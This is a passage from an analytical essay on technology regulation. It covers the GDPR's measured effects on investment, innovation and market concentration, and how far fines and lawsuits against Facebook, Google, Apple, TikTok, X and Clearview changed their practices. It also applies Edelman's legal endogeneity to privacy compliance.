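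Martin and von Grafenstein (2026), in their review *Innovation and the GDPR*, report that the number of monthly investment deals in the EU dropped by 22 to 25 percent compared with the United States and earlier trends, and that the average deal was up to 34 percent smaller. The published version of the study, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, found much smaller effects after the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 than after it took effect two years later. New companies, companies that used data and companies that sold to consumers lost the most.

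We would expect this pattern if the GDPR was responsible, but a boom in AI would also have widened the gap among companies that use data. American investment in AI more than doubled between 2018 and 2020 while Europe's stagnated, so the comparison cannot fully separate the two causes.

Total venture investment in the EU kept growing until 2021, yet ITIF's *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018) stated that investment had dropped by more than 50 percent since the law took effect. The early results it cited, including 18 percent fewer deals, covered only a few months and measured how far Europe had fallen behind a comparison group, which can happen even while investment is growing.

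American investors account for much of the gap. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that these investors became less likely to invest in a European company alone or as the leader of a group. Lead investors evaluate a company and organise its financing, so European founders may have lost advice and contacts as well as money.

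### A law that helps Google

If a privacy law requires every company to spend $200,000 a year on lawyers, records and software, a start-up with $1 million in revenue must spend 20 percent of it on compliance, while a company with $1 billion in revenue must spend 0.02 percent. A law meant to restrain large companies may therefore protect them from competitors, which should worry people who joined the techlash because those companies had too much power.

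Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tested this on the firms that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. They tracked more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17 percent. Google and Facebook gained market share.

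In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months. They also found that concentration increased and most suppliers lost market share. Even websites aimed at people outside the EU reduced their connections to suppliers.

Consent rules can also favour established companies. When one large telecommunications provider asked its customers again for permission to use their data, the share who agreed to some collection rose from 57 to 72 percent. Only 3.5 percent agreed to let it share data with other companies. A new firm that has no customers and needs data from other companies would struggle under such rules.

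The effect on website suppliers was partly temporary. By the end of 2018 the sites had roughly as many suppliers as before, and concentration had also fallen back, although the change lasted longer in advertising. *Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig, Binns and colleagues, 2021) examined nearly two million Android apps and found about as much tracking by outside companies as before, with a few large companies still dominant.

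This evidence is strongest against laws that impose the same duties on every company. Legislators can exempt small companies or write rules that apply only to large ones, as the EU did in its Digital Markets Act and California did in SB 53. But size thresholds can exempt companies that do serious harm, as the small firms Cambridge Analytica and Northpointe show.

### Hospitals and advertisers

Martin and von Grafenstein expected the GDPR to have only modest effects on innovation and rejected the app study, but they still concluded from their review of the evidence that the harm was significant. In a 2019 survey by ZEW, a German economic research institute, 35 percent of firms said the law had complicated innovation and fewer than 5 percent said it had helped. In surveys by the trade association Bitkom, the share of firms that blamed the GDPR for failed or abandoned projects rose from 14 percent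 in 2019 to more than half in 2020, and it stayed above half each year through 2024.

Measured effects are smaller than these complaints suggest. An analysis of the ZEW data up to 2020 found no overall fall in innovation. Sales of products new to the market fell by 0.9 percent, while sales of products new only to the firm rose by 1.8 percent. The managers surveyed may have exaggerated, or may have counted abandoned projects that never appeared in sales figures.

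Medical research may have suffered more. In a working paper covered by UCLA Anderson Review, Sukhun Kang and Jennifer Kao compared drug companies by how much research they had done in Europe before the GDPR. The companies that had done the most ran about 18 percent fewer Phase II trials, which test whether a drug works in patients. Their trials took longer and were less likely to finish, and younger firms fared worst. One Nordic research group said it had spent more time on compliance than on research.

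Online advertising, which the public complained about far more, adapted. On European news sites, the average number of cookies from outside companies fell from about 87 to 32 when the GDPR took effect, but later rose back to 58. An advertising company can test different consent banners to find the one that persuades the most people to agree, while a hospital with a cautious legal department may refuse to share its records. If this is typical, the GDPR has restricted some of the most valuable uses of data more than the uses that provoked the techlash.

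### Counting the benefits

Studies of the GDPR mostly measure things economists can count, such as apps, deals and market shares. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) points out that few studies in this field ask whether the law achieved its own aims. The measurements can also be ambiguous. One study, using data from the software company Adobe, found that websites recorded 12 percent fewer page views and less online revenue after the GDPR. But Goldberg, who co-wrote the study, explains in *Balancing Act* that some of the missing visitors may have come to the site and refused tracking, so part of the fall may reflect greater privacy rather than lost business.

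CNIL's *GDPR* (2025), a discussion paper by France's data protection regulator, argues that the costs are lower than the industry claims. It cites a study in which EU technology firms' profits fell by 2.1 percent but their sales did not. It also cites an estimate that more control over personal data would be worth £1.1 billion a year to British consumers. CNIL enforces the GDPR, so it too has an interest in the answer. It accepts that nobody has yet measured the law's overall effect on welfare.

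Some companies may even gain from complying. A 2025 study of large American financial firms found that those with more business in Europe later invested more in machine learning, possibly because the GDPR had forced them to organise their data. The study covered only 11 firms, all with far more money and expertise than a typical European business. A report summarised in Clifford Chance's *Exploring the economic impact of GDPR* found that individuals' new rights under the GDPR had made data use more transparent but had only partly improved their welfare.

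CNIL also replies that society is no worse off for losing an innovation that was harmful. A count of missing products gives equal weight to a personality quiz that secretly harvests data, like the one Aleksandr Kogan ran, and an app that reminds people to take their medicine. Kollnig and Binns add that many apps in the Play Store were near copies of popular ones with extra tracking software. Privacy law is partly meant to remove such products.

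This reply works only if the law mainly removes harmful products. About half of the apps in the Play Store asked for no sensitive permissions, and some of those disappeared too. The reply also doesn't justify the loss of a useful drug trial. To judge the GDPR, researchers would need to know what the missing products would have done, which legislators also didn't know when they wrote the law.

### Influence in Brussels and Washington

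Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, strengthened the argument in Brussels with a 2024 report on Europe's weak economic growth. Silicon Continent's *Is GDPR undermining innovation* quotes his count of around 100 laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. It also says that the GDPR halved the number of new apps, and that EU firms store 26 percent less data than American ones. Martin and von Grafenstein reject the study behind the 26 percent figure, partly because it found the largest gap among manufacturers, which have less reason than software companies to collect personal data.

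In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive on liability for harm from AI. That November it proposed the digital omnibus, which would narrow the definition of personal data and delay the AI Act. Martin and von Grafenstein disagree about how far such changes should go. Martin wants to relax the GDPR's limits on collecting and sharing data. Von Grafenstein thinks the law already permits much of the research that cautious institutions refuse to do, and would focus on clarifying its requirements.

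In 2024, Thierer proposed a "learning period" during which governments would hold back from new AI rules. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI in January 2025 and told agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. The Senate rejected a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, an idea similar to Thierer's, in 2025. By late 2026, members of Congress were instead proposing to let the government block dangerous models, a kind of permission requirement that Thierer wanted innovators to be spared.

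## Whether enforcement changes what firms do

Nemitz hopes law will restrain technology companies, and Thierer fears it will restrain them too much. Both assume that enforcement changes how companies behave. Since 2019 regulators, courts and private plaintiffs have tested this assumption in cases worth billions of dollars. A company that loses such a case may have to pay, give up a particular practice, or change how it makes most of its money, and many companies have done one of these without the others.

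### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the usual way of thinking about deterrence in 1968. A penalty deters a company that cares only about profit if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the probability that the company will have to pay, *F* is the size of the penalty, and *G* is what the company gains by breaking the law instead of obeying it. If a breach is worth $100 million and the company sees a one in four chance of paying, the penalty has to exceed $400 million.

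The best-known test is the $5 billion penalty that Facebook agreed to pay in July 2019 for deceiving users about their privacy. According to the FTC (2019), it was almost 20 times the largest earlier penalty worldwide for a privacy or data security breach. Facebook (2020) reported revenue of $70.7 billion for 2019, so the penalty was about 7 percent of revenue. It reduced the company's profit that year by about a fifth, to $18.5 billion.

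A single year's revenue is a poor measure of the gain, however, because the conduct lasted much longer. The FTC alleged that Facebook removed an important disclosure at the end of 2012 and kept sharing data about users' friends with some apps until at least June 2018. Facebook's revenue from 2013 to 2018 was about $162 billion. Even with a certain penalty, the deception would have been profitable if it added more than about 3 percent to revenue, assuming the extra sales cost little to make. If Facebook had expected a one in five chance of paying, the break-even point would have been 0.6 percent.

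Nobody outside Facebook knows how much the company gained from the deception. Facebook would have earned most of its advertising revenue even with honest privacy settings, so the penalty may well have exceeded the gain. But its shares rose on the day newspapers reported the planned settlement, which suggests that investors had expected something at least as bad.

The FTC could seek this penalty only because Facebook was already under an order from 2012. It generally cannot fine a company for a first act of deception, so for many companies *F* starts at zero.

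### What the Facebook order changed

The people who run a company may also fear personal penalties, which Becker's condition leaves out because it treats the company as a single rational decision-maker. Under the 20-year order that came with the penalty, Mark Zuckerberg has to certify every quarter that Facebook's privacy programme complies, and a false certification could expose him to civil and criminal penalties. The board had to create an independent privacy committee. Facebook also had to stop using phone numbers that users had supplied for security to target advertising, and to cut off app developers who could not justify their need for data.

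The FTC approved its settlement with Facebook by three votes to two. Rohit Chopra, who dissented, objected that it did not change the company's financial incentives or advertising methods. Facebook did not admit wrongdoing, and MPR News (2019) expected the fine to have little effect on its finances.

In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had not fully complied with the new order either, and proposed to bar it from profiting from data about minors. Meta disputed the allegations and challenged the proposal in court. The company had paid the money and accepted limits on several practices, but its business model was still advertising, which brought in 98.5 percent of its revenue in 2019 and about 98 percent in 2024.

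### Ireland's unpaid fines

Under the GDPR, authorities can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches. A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the authority in the country where it has its European headquarters. For Google, Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and X, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). In 2024 the DPC imposed more than half of the €1.2 billion in GDPR fines across Europe, according to The Irish Times' *Data protection watchdogs impose €1.2bn in fines in 2024* (2025).

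The DPC has collected very little of this money, according to figures that Foxe (2026) obtained under Ireland's freedom of information law and reported in *Data Protection Commission owed over €4 billion in fines*.

| Year of decision | Fines imposed | Paid by early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €785,000 | €75,000 |
| 2021 | €225 million | €800,000 |
| 2022 | just over €1 billion | €17 million |
| 2023 | €1.55 billion | €815,000 |
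| 2024 | €652 million | €582,500 |
| 2025 | more than €530 million | €125,000 |

By September 2026 the fines totalled about €4.5 billion, of which companies had paid barely €20 million, or less than 0.5% (The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026)). The DPC does not regard any of the fines as uncollectable. Irish law requires a court to confirm a fine before the DPC can collect it, and a company that appeals need not pay until the court has heard its case.

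Many of the appeals depend on a dispute over WhatsApp, which Meta owns. The DPC fined WhatsApp €225 million in 2021, after the European Data Protection Board, which settles disagreements between national authorities, required a larger fine than the DPC had proposed. WhatsApp challenged the Board's decision, but a lower EU court refused to hear the case. More than four years after the fine, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruled in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026) that WhatsApp could sue. It sent the case back without deciding whether WhatsApp's arguments were right.

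LinkedIn's appeal against a €310 million fine from October 2024 was also at a preliminary stage two years later, when Ireland's Supreme Court agreed to hear part of it (The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge* (2026)).

Delay makes a fine smaller in real terms, though a company is entitled to contest a fine of this size and a regulator can be wrong. In September 2026 the DPC fined Google €403 million for how it had handled users' location data between May 2018 and February 2020. That is roughly the average daily revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2019. Google challenged the fine in court in November (The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026)). If Google loses and pays at the end of 2028 without interest, and can earn 8 percent a year on its money until then, the fine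 would be equivalent to paying only about €187 million at the end of 2018, when the conduct was still going on.

### Did the fines change anything?

Duball reports in *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry* that Google said the penalty concerned "historical policies" it had revised at various points since 2019. If so, the practice changed years before the fine. European consumer groups had complained in 2018, the DPC opened its inquiry in February 2020, and 40 American states reached a $391.5 million settlement with Google over similar location settings in November 2022. Google may have responded to any of these, to bad publicity, or to customers who wanted more control. The DPC also gave Google six months to bring its current practices into line, so the regulator evidently thought something might still be wrong.

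The DPC's largest fine shows another way for a company to avoid changing. In May 2023 it fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, where intelligence agencies might obtain it, and ordered the company to suspend the transfers within about five months. In July the EU and the United States completed a new agreement that made such transfers lawful again, so Meta never had to stop them.

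TikTok may have to pay a fine over its data transfers to China before it has to change them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) fined it €530 million over the transfers in 2025 and ordered it to suspend them unless it complied with the GDPR. In June 2026, the Irish High Court upheld the fine but told the DPC to reconsider the suspension (Stanciuc, 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*). The court objected to the procedure, and the DPC said it would decide "in the coming period" whether to seek new sanctions (The News International, 2026, *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review*).

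Even unpaid fines can have some effect. The Irish Times' *TikTok's Irish arm cuts headcount by 600* (2026) reports that TikTok's Irish company has set aside more than €900 million for legal claims. Companies normally make such provisions when they think they will probably have to pay, so TikTok's managers seem to take the fines seriously.

### Meta's changing reasons for personalised advertising

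Meta's advertising in Europe has been a long test of whether law can change a business model. When the GDPR took effect in 2018, Meta relied on its contract with users as the legal basis for personalised advertising. Ireland's Data Protection Commission rejected this in January 2023, again after pressure from other authorities, and fined Meta €390 million. Meta then claimed a "legitimate interest" in showing the ads, until the EU's highest court cast serious doubt on that argument in July. In November 2023, Meta began asking Europeans to choose between accepting personalised advertising and paying for an ad-free version, initially €9.99 a month on the web.

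In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) because this choice left users who refused without a free alternative that used less of their data. It fined Apple €500 million on the same day for preventing app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store.

The DMA allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover (The News International, *Apple loses legal challenge against EU Big Tech rules*, 2026). Each company's fine was about one seven-hundredth of a year's revenue. But if the companies did not comply, the Commission could also have added a daily penalty of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. At the maximum rate, Meta would have owed about $22 million a day, exceeding its original fine in less than two weeks.

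Apple and Meta both changed their terms. Apple announced new App Store rules in June 2025, on the last day the Commission had allowed, although it replaced some of the old restrictions with new fees. Meta agreed to offer Europeans a free version with less personalised advertisements from January 2026. Unlike the Irish fines, a daily penalty grows until the company complies, which gives the company a reason to act while its appeal is pending.

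Apple and Meta challenged their fines in the EU's General Court. Companies challenging Commission fines can generally provide a bank guarantee instead of paying at once. Separate cases about which services the DMA covers or how it applies have had mixed results. Apple lost a challenge to the rules for its operating system and app stores in July 2026, though it can appeal on points of law (South China Morning Post's *Apple loses challenges against EU rules to curb Big Tech* (2026)). Meta had won part of a DMA case a month earlier (Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026)).

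Companies can also respond to a law by offering less. Apple has held back several features in Europe, including one that displays an iPhone's screen on a Mac, and has blamed the DMA. Euronews' *The EU's DMA* (June 2026) summed up the law's results as fines, delayed features and unclear benefits.

### X and TikTok under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to assess and reduce risks to users and to be open about advertising. Its maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The Commission issued the first fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025. It found that X's blue checkmarks misled users, because anyone could pay for one without a real identity check. It also found that X's public record of advertisements was inadequate and that the company obstructed researchers who wanted data.

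X went to court to challenge its €120 million EU fine, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government is joining the case to help overturn it. A company with US government support has another reason to resist, because a trade dispute could cost the EU far more than the fine.

The Commission had obtained a quicker result from TikTok without a fine. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, in France and Spain. The Commission opened an investigation and threatened to suspend the rewards because they might be addictive, especially for children. TikTok withdrew them within days and in August made a binding promise not to bring them back anywhere in the EU. The timing leaves little doubt that the Commission's action caused this clear change in conduct. But TikTok gave up only a new scheme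 in two countries and kept the recommendation system that holds users' attention in its main app.

### Google's two monopoly cases

American antitrust remedies could change a business model directly. In a civil monopoly case, the government cannot seek a fine like those under the GDPR, but it can ask a judge to change a company's contracts or break the company up.

The Justice Department sued Google over internet search in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly by paying companies such as Apple to make its search engine the default. Google spent more than $26 billion on these deals in 2021. The government asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser and to restrict the payments.

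Mehta refused to order a sale in September 2025. He barred exclusive contracts and told Google to share some search data with competitors, but he let it keep paying to be the default. He later limited default deals to one year. He held back partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines since the case started. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government appealed in February.

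The second case concerns the technology websites use to sell advertising space. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolised both the software publishers use to manage that space and the exchange where they auction it. The government wanted her to order the sale of the exchange, AdX, while Google proposed to change how it operated. At closing arguments in November 2025, Brinkema worried that a sale would take too long because Google would appeal. Google had already paid about $2.3 million to cover the government's damages claim, which removed the need for a jury.

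A sale of AdX would go further than any of the European fines, but it would affect only a modest part of Google. Google's entire business of placing ads on other companies' sites and apps, which includes AdX, brought in about 9 percent of Alphabet's revenue in 2024.

### The FTC loses to Meta

The FTC asked for a more drastic remedy in December 2020, when it sued to make Facebook sell Instagram and WhatsApp. It argued that Facebook had bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 to remove competitors. The FTC had reviewed the Instagram purchase in 2012 and allowed it.

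Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in the FTC's monopoly case in November 2025. The FTC had to prove that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the trial, regardless of its position a decade earlier. The agency defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which excluded TikTok and YouTube. But Americans now spent only 17 percent of their time on Facebook, and 7 percent of their time on Instagram, looking at posts from friends. Boasberg concluded that Meta competed with TikTok and YouTube for the rest of that time. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

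The case supports two complaints about enforcement. The FTC probably weakened its case by not suing in 2014, before TikTok existed. The ruling also shows that a company's size and its profits from personal data are not illegal in themselves. Even when social networks face real competition, they can all profile their users.

### Faces in Illinois

Illinois relies mainly on private lawsuits to enforce its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of a person's face or fingerprints. People whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless, without proving that they lost money. The law therefore raises both the likelihood and the size of a penalty, because anyone affected can sue and the potential damages grow with the number of people affected.

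The law professor Daniel Solove, writing on TeachPrivacy, regards private lawsuits as essential because the enforcement of privacy laws is so often weak.

Facebook users in Illinois sued the company in 2015 over a feature that recognised people's faces in photographs and suggested their names. Facebook agreed to settle for $550 million, and Zacks, an investment research firm, attributed much of the increase in Facebook's administrative costs at the end of 2019 to the settlement. The judge thought the amount was too low, and Facebook raised its offer to $650 million. About 1.6 million people eventually received roughly $400 each. The class had as many as 6.9 million members, so if Facebook had lost at trial, the minimum damages could have approached $6.9 billion, more than ten times the settlement.

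In November 2021 Facebook closed its face recognition system and said it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people worldwide. No European fine had produced so large a change. The Illinois case was one possible reason. Others were the FTC's 2019 order, which had restricted the company's use of facial recognition, and the damaging internal documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had released a few weeks earlier. Facebook cited public concern and uncertainty about future rules. In 2024 it brought back facial recognition for a narrower purpose, to detect advertisements that misuse celebrities' faces.

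Other companies' behaviour is better evidence of the law's effect because they treated Illinois differently from other states. Sony did not sell its Aibo robot dog, which recognises faces, in Illinois. In 2018 Google launched a popular feature that matched users' selfies with paintings, but withheld it in Illinois and in Texas, which has its own biometric law. Public opinion and technology were much the same in neighbouring states, so the law is the obvious explanation. A law was also the obvious explanation when Netflix kept its Facebook feature out of the United States.

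### Clearview's unusual settlement

Clearview AI built its business on a database of billions of faces copied from the internet without consent. Data protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined it more than €90 million in total. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, denies that the GDPR applies to it and called the Dutch fine unenforceable. The fines (*F*) are large for a small company, but the probability that it will have to pay them (*p*) may be close to zero.

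The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview in Illinois in 2020. Under a settlement in May 2022, Clearview agreed never to sell access to its database to most private companies in the United States, and not to sell it to the police in Illinois for five years. Clearview had already said in 2020, after the first lawsuits, that it would stop serving private customers, but the settlement made that promise enforceable. The settlement closed off a possible source of income, although the police were already Clearview's main customers and most American forces could still buy the service.

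In a separate class action over Clearview's use of people's faces, the company did not have enough money to pay the damages it might owe, so the plaintiffs accepted a 23 percent stake in it, worth about $52 million at the time. They would therefore receive more money if Clearview's business grew. A judge approved the deal in March 2025 over the objections of 22 states and the District of Columbia.

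Large awards can also prompt a legislature to weaken a law. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a company could violate the act each time it scanned the same person. White Castle, a hamburger chain whose workers logged in to its computers with their fingerprints, estimated that it might owe $17 billion. The state amended the act in 2024 so that repeated scans of one person count as a single violation.

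### Which cases changed what

| Case | Money | Practice | Business model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC and Facebook, 2019 | $5 billion paid | New limits on app developers and on the use of phone numbers | Unchanged |
| Irish GDPR fines | About €20 million of €4.5 billion paid by September 2026 | Some changes, often before the fine | Largely unchanged |
| DMA, Apple and Meta | €700 million in fines, both challenged | New App Store terms and a free choice of less personalised advertisements | Some pressure on App Store fees and targeted advertising |
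| DSA, X | €120 million fine, challenged | X must correct its checkmarks, advertising record and access for researchers | Not directly affected |
| DSA, TikTok Lite | No fine | TikTok withdrew the rewards | Unchanged |
| Google search | No fine available | Ban on exclusive contracts, with both sides appealing | Google may still pay to be the default |
| Google advertising technology | About $2.3 million paid | No remedy ordered by November 2025 | The government sought the sale of AdX |
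| FTC and Meta, 2025 | None | None | The court rejected a break-up, and the FTC appealed |
| Illinois and Facebook | $650 million paid | Facebook closed photo tagging by face | Unchanged |
| Illinois and Clearview | A stake worth about $52 million | Ban on most private sales | Partly restricted |

The largest individual payments came from American settlements, in which a company pays to avoid a trial. European fines were larger in total, but companies had less reason to stop fighting them. Neither kind of payment predicts how much a company changes. Facebook kept its advertising business after paying $5 billion, while TikTok withdrew a product without paying anything.

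Most of the practices that companies gave up contributed little to their revenue. Facebook could sell advertisements without tagging faces, and TikTok could sell them without paying people to watch. The DMA affected the companies' main income more directly, and Apple and Meta conceded less and went to court. The Los Angeles verdict over addictive design also affected the core business, and Meta and Google appealed.

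The record of fines also leaves out the violations that the law prevented, which may be its greatest successes. If a company's lawyers persuade it to drop an illegal idea before launch, no regulator opens a case and outsiders may never find out. The record therefore makes enforcement look less effective than it is.

### Too little enforcement

*Narrowing Data Protection's Enforcement Gap* (Lancieri 2022) describes a wide gap between what privacy laws require and what companies do. None of the more than 20 independent studies that Lancieri reviewed found meaningful compliance with the GDPR or California's privacy law. In one study, 92 percent of Europe's most visited websites tracked people before giving them any notice, and 85 percent tracked them as much or more after they had opted out. When Ireland's Data Protection Commission checked 38 large organisations more than 18 months after the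 GDPR took effect, 92 percent were breaking the rules on cookies.

Lancieri argues that small budgets are only part of the reason data protection law is poorly enforced. Companies know far more about their data practices than regulators or users do, which makes violations expensive to find and prove. The largest companies can also use their market power to resist lawsuits, influence policy and keep customers who dislike the companies' data practices. He proposes using fines to fund independent watchdogs, rewarding employees who report violations, and making regulators more open about their work.

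The DPC's workload fits this account. It received 16,160 new cases from individuals in 2025, 45 percent more than in 2024, but concluded only 11,734, according to Telecompaper's *DPC publishes annual report; new research into 'sharenting'*. It completed four large inquiries that year. By February 2026 it had five open into X alone, as well as others into TikTok, Google and Meta (The Irish Times, *How Ireland’s regulators are taking action against Big Tech*, 2026).

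If weak enforcement is the main problem, a faster regulator should get better results from the same companies. France provides some evidence that it does. Its regulator, CNIL, can enforce the EU's separate rules on cookies without going through Ireland. At the end of 2021, it fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million under an existing rule because their sites made cookies easier to accept than to refuse. It gave them three months to change this or pay €100,000 a day. Google announced a "reject all" button in April 2022 and introduced it across Europe.

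### Rules that leave the business lawful

The other explanation is that the companies could obey these laws fully and still do most of what the public dislikes. *Privacy Law's Reality Check* (2025) argues that privacy laws concentrate on procedures such as consent when they should protect people's privacy directly. Google's new button let people refuse cookies, but Google could still track everyone who accepted them. The Illinois law allows a company to scan anyone's face if that person signs a form. Viljoen's argument about lawful conduct predicts this result, since a regulator can only punish what the law forbids.

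A change Apple made in 2021 suggests that the content of a rule can matter a great deal. Apple began requiring apps on its phones to ask users plainly whether the apps could track them across other companies' apps and websites. Almost every iPhone user saw the question, and many refused. Meta estimated that this would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022, twice the FTC's penalty. Although Apple imposed no fine, the change seems to have cost Meta more than any regulator had. The estimate is Meta's own, however, and Apple had commercial reasons for the change. Meta's revenue also recovered the next year as it found other ways to target advertisements.

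This explanation would gain support if a company's profits and treatment of users stayed the same after a regulator certified that it fully complied, and lose support if strict enforcement of existing rules made a company abandon personalised advertising. Neither has clearly happened, but the evidence so far suggests that the two explanations account for different failures. Slow enforcement explains why companies have not paid Ireland's fines and why many websites ignored clear rules on cookies, but not why Facebook's advertising business continued after a penalty that the company paid in full.

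Two developments should help to separate them further. If the courts reject WhatsApp's case and companies have to pay most of Ireland's fines, researchers can see whether those companies then collect less data than similar ones that paid nothing. Meta's new choice for users in Europe tests the rule itself. If most users keep fully personalised advertising when asked fairly and simply, enforcing a consent rule faster would do little to change the business, and legislators who wanted to change it would have to restrict the advertising directly.

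## Who decides what legal standards mean

Before anyone can enforce a law, someone has to decide what it requires. Legislatures often leave this open by using words such as "reasonable", "fair" or "appropriate". The GDPR, for example, requires companies to protect personal data with "appropriate" security measures. A court may eventually rule on what that means, but a company's own lawyers and managers have to choose the measures long before then. If judges and regulators later accept common practice as the meaning of the law, companies have in effect written the standard they must meet.

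Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law at the University of California, Berkeley, called this process legal endogeneity. She developed the idea by studying American law against discrimination at work, and other scholars have since applied it to privacy.

### From a vague law to a company policy

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate on the basis of race, sex, religion and some other characteristics, but does not define discrimination. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) describes Edelman's account of what happened next.

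An employer's personnel staff and lawyers had to turn the statute into instructions. Their job was to protect the company, so they tended to present the law as a risk of lawsuits rather than a duty to end discrimination. To reduce that risk, they set up arrangements that resembled legal institutions, such as written policies, complaint procedures and diversity offices. Edelman called these symbolic structures. They can do good if the people who run them can overrule a manager, but they amount to symbolic compliance if the company never enforces its policy or its reviewers reject every complaint.

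Managers then reinterpreted the law in their own terms. Employees who suspected discrimination usually went to a company officer before going to court, and the company's staff decided whether the complaint had merit. Employers' lawyers could point to this procedure to discourage employees from suing. Managers also began to use the term "diversity", which in their writing could include differences in dress or communication style as well as race and sex.

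In the last stage, courts adopted the companies' view. Judges first mentioned an employer's policies, then treated them as relevant evidence, and sometimes came to treat their existence as proof that the employer had not discriminated. The Supreme Court gave employers another reason to adopt such policies in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998). Under that ruling, an employer can defend itself in some harassment cases by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its procedures.

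### How judges treated employers' policies

*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) tested this last stage on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students searched each opinion for 45 kinds of company policy, office or procedure. They recorded "deference" when a judge used one of these as evidence of fairness without examining whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it did not.

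*Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000) illustrates the second kind. The employer's policy required a woman to report harassment first to her immediate supervisor, who was the man she accused. The policy also gave her no protection against retaliation. The judge acknowledged these defects but ruled for the employer, because "any reasonable policy will do".

Deference became more common over time. In the trial courts, it occurred in 20 to 30 percent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and more than 35 percent by 1999. In the appeals courts, it occurred in none of the sampled opinions before 1980 but almost 30 percent by the mid-1990s. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011), an earlier analysis of the same sample, found that judges were most likely to defer when the employee had little clout or when the case depended on something they could not observe, such as the employer's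 motives.

Employees fared much worse when judges deferred. Each additional structure a judge deferred to was associated with about two-thirds lower odds of the employee winning at least part of the case, after adjusting for factors such as the type of claim and the judge's politics. An employee who otherwise had an even chance would have had about one chance in four. The odds were almost as low as when a judge had examined a structure and found it adequate.

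Judges might have decided for the employer first and mentioned its policies afterwards to justify the result. To test this, Krieger and colleagues separately examined employers' requests to win without a trial in cases that depended on intent. Judges deciding such requests may not draw inferences against the employee, yet the link between judicial deference and employee defeat was just as strong. The researchers acknowledged that they still could not prove which came first. They also had no independent measure of whether discrimination had occurred. If employers with formal procedures discriminated less, their employees would have brought weaker cases, which could explain some of the difference.

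Some company measures are more than symbolic. Krieger and colleagues cite research in which employers appointed more women and minorities as managers when they had to meet specific goals and deadlines for hiring or promoting them. Diversity training and networking programmes achieved little. Employers made more progress when someone outside the company could check the result.

### Waldman's study of privacy staff

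Ari Waldman, a law professor, believes the same thing is happening to privacy law, and his argument follows Edelman's closely. Over several years he interviewed engineers, lawyers and privacy staff, attended their conferences and online seminars, surveyed companies that sell compliance software, and watched demonstrations of their products.

| Stage | Discrimination law | Privacy law |
|---|---|---|
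| Ambiguous law | Title VII does not define discrimination | The GDPR requires data protection "by design" but gives companies little guidance on how to achieve it |
| Compliance as risk | Staff try to prevent lawsuits | Staff try to avoid fines, lawsuits and bad publicity |
| Symbolic structures | Policies, complaint procedures and diversity offices | Checklists, impact assessments and privacy offices |
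| Managerial reinterpretation | Equality becomes one part of a broader idea of diversity | Privacy becomes a matter of efficiency and customer loyalty |
| Deference | Judges infer fairness from a policy | Regulators accept a company's own account of its privacy programme |

Companies can turn the impact assessment, a safeguard for individuals, into protection for themselves. Under the GDPR, a company planning a high-risk use of data must first assess the risks to the people concerned, such as discrimination or the exposure of a medical condition. A lawyer who had worked at a large firm told Waldman that, in practice, many such programmes dealt more with risks to the company. Eleven of the 13 compliance professionals he asked agreed with one executive's description: "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us". A former Google employee recalled a manager saying that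 a design could proceed because "privacy checked the boxes".

Waldman's clearest example of deference involves the FTC, which ordered Google after a 2011 privacy case to have an outside assessor report on its privacy programme every two years. The first report concluded that Google had a process for identifying privacy risks, but the evidence it cited was Google's own answers to the assessor's questions.

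The FTC tried to correct this mistake in its 2019 order against Facebook, although Waldman thought the order repeated it. The order requires Facebook's assessor to gather facts, take samples and run tests, and not to rely primarily on what managers say. This wording is better, but it does not guarantee a more thorough assessment.

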